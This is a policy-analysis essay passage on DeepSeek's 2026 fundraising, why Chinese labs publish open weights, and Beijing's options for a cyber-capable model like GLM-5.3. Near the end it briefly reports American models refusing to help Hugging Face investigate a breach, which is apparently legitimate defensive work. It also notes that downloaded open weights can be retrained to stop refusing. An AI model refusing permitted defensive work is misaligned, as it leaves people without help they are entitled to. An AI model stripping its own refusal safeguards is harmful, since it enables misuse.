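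A second, larger round followed in October. The most detailed account is The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes company records that confirm many of the investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

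| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation of DeepSeek | above $50 billion | about $92 billion |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2 percent | 27 percent |

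In February 2025, Xu guessed that DeepSeek's old structure had a good chance of lasting another year or two, and it lasted sixteen months. He thought looser export controls might end it sooner, because DeepSeek would then need a lot of money to buy chips. Instead, scarcity made the second round bigger. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. According to The Information, DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, partly because of the higher chip prices and partly to build a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed.

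Smith's prediction about a hyperscaler came partly true. Tencent is now one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, but Liang reportedly turned down Alibaba because he didn't want to dilute his control, Irene Zhang said on ChinaTalk's July podcast. DeepSeek has also not moved entirely into a partner's cloud, and is reportedly building its own large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

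DeepSeek's clearest known staff loss is still the researcher who left for Xiaomi, whom Interconnected names as Luo Fuli. Luo now leads Xiaomi's AI work and was one of the 31 researchers credited on all five papers in the Hoover study. Ottinger said in July 2026 that Chinese AI companies all poach employees from each other, so DeepSeek is unlikely to be immune. Recruitment is one of the stated purposes of DeepSeek's new funding.

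### Smith's four signs in late 2026

Direct state funding is the one sign of ties to the state that has clearly appeared. The national AI fund invested in both rounds. Its billion yuan was the only state money in the first round and made up 2 percent of the total. In October, state-owned companies, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, invested much larger sums.

The evidence for state control is much weaker. In the first round, investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt. ETO says Liang kept full voting control, which is slightly too strong if the fund kept its votes. But the fund's billion yuan bought at most about 0.3 percent of a company worth over $50 billion, and an ordinary vote on a stake that size can't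 overrule him. Neither 智东西 nor Yicai Global mentions a golden share or a state-appointed director.

Little evidence suggests that DeepSeek has privileged access to compute. China Mobile and China Telecom both run large data centres and could offer DeepSeek better terms now that they own part of it. But DeepSeek doubled its fundraising because chips had become expensive, so it does not seem to be getting them cheaply from the government.

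Large government contracts also don't appear to be an important source of income for DeepSeek. Zhang said Z.ai leads Chinese labs in installing models on customers' own machines, with some government work. Government income is the sign most relevant to the Lenovo comparison, and by that measure DeepSeek doesn't look much like Lenovo so far.

### Is DeepSeek a national champion?

In a report written with colleagues after he visited Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" and writes that its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. The ownership claim was accurate but easy to read too much into, since the state's known stake at the time was a fraction of a percent, held by the national AI fund.

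That month, Zhang doubted that DeepSeek had accepted the role. She told ChinaTalk that plenty of state funds would have been excited to invest, and that Liang could have taken far more money from them. Instead, he had put in 20 billion yuan of his own to secure his control. According to Graylin, Chinese start-ups with international ambitions often resist state shareholders because these shareholders can become a liability abroad.

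The October round weakens Zhang's argument, because Liang did then take about 28 billion yuan of state money, 27 percent of the round. But that money bought a limited share of the company. The investors in the second round's investment vehicle together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's share is just under 5 percent if it is proportional to the money it put in.

DeepSeek now fits the definition of a national champion better than it did in July, at least in its funding. It is less clear whether it serves the state's goals in return, and Zhang's point about Liang's independence is still somewhat persuasive. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. Investors without votes would find it hard to make him change course, although the reported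 voting terms cover only the first round.

### Can a lab keep its culture after taking investment?

Xu's warning that outside money would ruin DeepSeek assumes that investors' expectations change how researchers work. In January 2025, Xu listed Moonshot among the labs with revenue targets to meet, but Ottinger, who preferred Moonshot's relaxed culture to MiniMax's, thought its researchers were "in it for the long haul". Zhang added that Moonshot had not pushed hard to make money and called it "kind of a purist".

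Many of the people Ottinger met there were in their thirties and had ties to Carnegie Mellon, which also set them apart from Liang's preferred recruits. If her impression is right, a Chinese lab can keep a calm research culture even if it has outside investors and doesn't rely on new graduates from local universities.

One visit can't establish much more than that, because visitors tend to meet the people a company wants them to meet. Ottinger didn't explain what seemed less healthy about MiniMax, which is a listed company and may face more pressure from shareholders. Staff turnover, working hours and how each lab divides scarce chips between research and customers would be better evidence.

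## Why Chinese labs publish their models, and whether Beijing will keep allowing it

DeepSeek and Moonshot both let anyone download their best models for free. Xu, who once worked at the code-sharing site GitHub, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that this practice is older than the AI labs. He said Chinese engineers had built their careers on free Western software, and by about 2018 or 2019 many of them wanted to produce some of their own. They are thrilled when a Silicon Valley company uses it and will fix its bugs in the middle of the night without pay.

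Xu thought they cared less about money than recognition. They know that foreigners often attribute Chinese technology to cheating or theft, and a Western company's reliance on their code proves otherwise. Schneider also saw idealism and national pride in Liang's interviews with Waves. In his reading, Liang spoke in 2023 mostly of giving something to the world, and in 2024 of showing that Chinese engineers could do original work.

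DeepSeek could act on these feelings because High-Flyer paid its bills. Other Chinese companies were more calculating. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?*, a companion article to the interview, quotes Baidu's founder Robin Li calling open source "a kind of IQ tax". Alibaba published its Qwen models and made money by selling customers the cloud services to run them on.

When Ottinger visited Chinese labs, researchers gave her much the same explanation as Xu had. They had learned from open-source software before the AI boom and wanted to give something back, she said on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* podcast in July 2026. Some said openness was "in our blood". She already knew Xu's explanation, since her name is on the 2025 interview, and researchers have good reason to sound idealistic in front of a foreign visitor. Still, her account came from people who build the models, while Xu was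 describing Chinese programmers in general.

### What open weights cost a lab

Xu toured the leading labs in spring 2026 and found them less united than he expected. He reports in Interconnected that they were splitting over whether to publish models with a trillion parameters or more. Some saw no point in publishing a model that nobody can run on a local machine, and preferred to charge for access through their own servers. Others treated openness at that size as almost a religious duty, but the labs that told Xu this belonged to conglomerates with plenty of other income. Moonshot has no such parent, yet in July it published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

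Schneider thinks giving models away leaves labs with too little to sell. He argued on the July podcast that Anthropic is worth around a trillion dollars because it has good models and can also serve customers on a huge scale. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot also lack a second business that gains when models become cheap, as Nvidia's chip sales do. He accepts that their chief executives believe in openness, but expects the need for money to push them towards closed models.

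Some customers do pay for models they could download. Graylin and colleagues report that demand from abroad now drives the labs' growth, while ordinary text services earn little in China. Few businesses want to run a model of K3's size themselves, so a lab can publish the weights and still sell access. Moonshot also kept some control over K3. In its announcement, carried in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot lets anyone use the model internally or build it into a product, but refers other users to a special licence. Schneider doubts whether such income can pay for ever larger models.

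### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, days after Moonshot launched K3. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, finds four themes in the speech (openness, safety, cultural diversity and global governance by consensus) and thinks openness runs through all four. But Xi also called for early warning of risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

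Ottinger was unsure that the government values openness for its own sake. She said Chinese AI researchers were listening to Xi and wonder whether they might face a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder Jack Ma. Xi may have wanted to reassure them that the government was on their side. Ottinger had noted earlier in the podcast that they weren't his only audience, since he also spoke at length about cooperation with developing countries.

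Zakaria, more cynically, suspected that many labs would like to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. Xu's tour supports the first suspicion, since some labs were already keeping their largest models behind a paywall. The second is weaker, because Zhang replied that Xi had not criticised closed models, and ByteDance's lab, the competitor Xu's hosts feared most, is proudly closed.

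Schneider compared the speech with the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, which promised an open China weeks before Beijing began punishing South Korea economically over a missile defence system. Loke, by contrast, sees a lasting commitment to openness that has grown since the first American technology sanctions in 2018, but she includes shared know-how and infrastructure in that openness as well as open weights. Beijing could therefore hold back a particular model and still call itself the open country. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, made a similar point to ChinaTalk shortly before the speech. He doubted that Beijing would impose wide limits on open source, but thought it could add security checks before release without giving up the claim to openness.

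### When an open model becomes dangerous

Beijing has backed open-source software since the early 2000s, when it supported a Chinese operating system, Red Flag Linux, to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. But AI models carry a risk that operating systems do not. In February 2025 Schneider told Xu that people could use DeepSeek's models to write poems but not to hack their city's hospital system. He expected the models to become capable of such hacking eventually, and his "base case" was that Beijing would then control which ones companies could release. ChinaTalk's companion article also quotes him comparing the models to guns, which China does not let civilians buy.

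Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model.

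In June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might respond. The table gives the article's odds.

| | Staged access | Open release | Secret state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottinger | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Schneider | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Zhang | 25% | 30% | 45% |

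Zakaria wrote the story in which the lab publishes its model openly, as it did with earlier ones. He saw no sign that officials check new models for hacking ability, so they might discover that a model is dangerous only after its release. Schneider asked on the podcast whether the danger might be small, since defenders can use the same model to repair their systems.

Ottinger thought the Chinese government already believed something like that. It has collected undisclosed software flaws for years and believes it has domestic insurgencies under control. She was more worried, because criminals could sell the attacks such a model makes possible. She predicted that the real embarrassment for Beijing would come when a cyberattack shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in another country.

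Zhang thinks secret state use is the most likely outcome. In her story, the government keeps the full model and lets the lab publish a weakened one. She argues that China has enough good labs to spare one from the global competition, and that it has a long history of secret strategic projects. A hidden model would also be easy to miss, because nobody has a confident estimate of how much computing power China has.

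Ottinger ranks this last, reasoning that private labs have done so well on their own that the Party may doubt the state could do better. Zakaria objects that officials would have to learn that a model was exceptional before its release, and then believe it.

### Ottinger's case for staged access

Ottinger favours staged access partly because Beijing could copy Glasswing. Staged access would also let the government protect its systems and eventually give Chinese developers better tools, which she thinks it badly wants to do to raise productivity.

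Her story starts with a speech by a senior official, who implies that companies should share exceptional models with ministries and large firms before releasing them. Z.ai realises what its new model can do and takes a plan to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. Ministries and essential state companies, such as the electricity grid operator, get access first. They look for holes in their own systems while the Ministry of State Security looks for holes in other countries' systems. Two months later, regulators give access to provincial governments and trusted technology companies. Most other Chinese firms wait several more months. Foreigners and the general public eventually get a weakened version, and Z.ai sells access to the better one.

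Sheehan and Xu had expected much the same order when they spoke to ChinaTalk. That conversation took place before the article appeared, and Ottinger may have drawn on it, so their agreement is not independent support. Sheehan and Xu also said the CAC could manage such a scheme because companies already send it test results before a release and give it access to the model, though most of the testing concerns political content. Sheehan expected the CAC to add tests of hacking ability. Xu stressed that Anthropic had designed Glasswing and picked its members, whereas in China a government agency would do both.

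Ending the restrictions would be harder than starting them. An official who approves a release may take the blame for any attack that follows, while one who asks for more tests risks little. Ottinger therefore expects "evaluate first, release later" to turn into endless evaluation. Repairs are also slow. She mentioned serious flaws in Microsoft's code that went unrepaired for eight years after someone reported them. In her story, officials give way only when American models pull further ahead.

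Rival labs would resist as well. Ottinger thought Anthropic could give Mythos to Microsoft because Microsoft was not a serious competitor in building models. In China even the delivery company Meituan trains its own, so a lab that shared its model with trusted companies would be giving its best work to its rivals. Zhang couldn't think of anything China's big technology companies had cooperated on. Zakaria added that a lab short of cash loses income every week it waits. He thought a small lab might share more willingly than Alibaba, but Schneider replied that small labs are tied to the giants. Moonshot, for example, gets its computing power from Alibaba.

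Ottinger also worries about who will advise the government. Everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief officials, she writes, has a stake in the AI race, which could be a "powerfully perverse incentive". She doesn't say how it would bias their advice. A lab might play down the danger of its own model to get it released, or exaggerate the danger of a competitor's.

These obstacles give good reason to doubt that staged access would run smoothly, but less reason to doubt that Beijing would try it. That may be why she still puts it first.

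### Only as safe as the law requires

After her visits, Ottinger thought Chinese labs would make their models only as safe as the law requires. The labs are short of computing power, and she couldn't tell whether researchers who talked about safety believed in it or only knew that foreigners cared about it. She said that if the government relies on labs to report their models' dangerous hacking abilities, "we are in a bad spot", and open release becomes likely.

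Other visitors in 2026 formed similar impressions. Graylin reports that the leading labs generally treat safety as compliance. Researchers told Xu that everyone wants AI to be safe but that the government should work out how. In Interconnected, Xu attributes this to the political system, which gives ordinary researchers few ways to influence policy, so they see little point in spending time on it. Several people also told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave labs with too little computing power for safety tests. That claim suits companies that want more chips, although Ottinger mentions the same shortage.

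Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference with Graylin, was more hopeful. He described a growing network of Chinese institutes that tested advanced models, of which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was perhaps the most capable. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand to see a company's model before release. Sheehan said the tests the CAC required in July did not cover hacking ability. So China was getting better at finding dangerous abilities, but its rules did not require labs to look for them.

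### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot had launched K3 as an online service first and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Ottinger wondered on the podcast whether the wait meant that labs were thinking harder about safety. Moonshot released the weights that day, as Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. It doesn't seem to have presented the wait as a safety measure. Z.ai publicly cited safety when it delayed a model in August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese lab had done so, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

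That model was GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws, and announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, under controlled conditions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported the next day.

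GLM-5.3 came close to the kind of model ChinaTalk had imagined. In September, Fasano and colleagues found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close in ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside checks matter. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models.

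Fasano and colleagues also judged that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse. Z.ai had described several, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing.

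Xu argued in July that publishing weights matters less than people fear, because the most capable models need more hardware than most attackers can get. That argument is less reassuring for GLM-5.3, which needs less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on a single server with eight data-centre chips, which a criminal group could rent.

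Open weights also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the site where many labs publish their models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help.

### How the forecasts fared

GLM-5.3's release best fits Zakaria's open-release scenario, which allowed for a delay of about a week. For two weeks it looked a little like Ottinger's scenario, but the lab announced the programme, the wait was much shorter than she had imagined, and the public got the weights in the end.

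Ottinger had rated that outcome second most likely, at 35 percent, and one release can't show that her odds were wrong. She had said on the podcast that open release would become more likely if American models were already well ahead, because Beijing could tell itself that "the floodgates are open". By August Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. The timing fits her argument, but it doesn't show why officials allowed the release. The release counts more against Schneider's forecast, which gave that outcome only 20 percent. Zhang's forecast is almost impossible to check, since a secret model would leave little public trace.

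Z.ai's two weeks of extra testing are also some evidence against Ottinger's view that labs do only what the law requires, though weaker evidence if the CAC informally asked for the delay. Sheehan says the CAC is in constant touch with the labs, and he would be very surprised if a company released a powerful model without warning it.

The government may yet use export controls to limit which models labs can publish. In early July, Reuters reported that officials had met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Lab leaders told Graylin the same month that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing their weights. He suggests that the labs may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than a general ban on open weights.

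Sheehan recalled that the Ministry of Commerce attended those meetings. The ministry usually has little to do with testing AI, but it controls exports. He also recalled that China added recommendation algorithms to its export control list when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale. A similar listing for model weights would let officials block a particular release without banning open models in general. The listing would have to come before the lab published the weights, and GLM-5.3's weights came out about seven weeks after the Reuters report.
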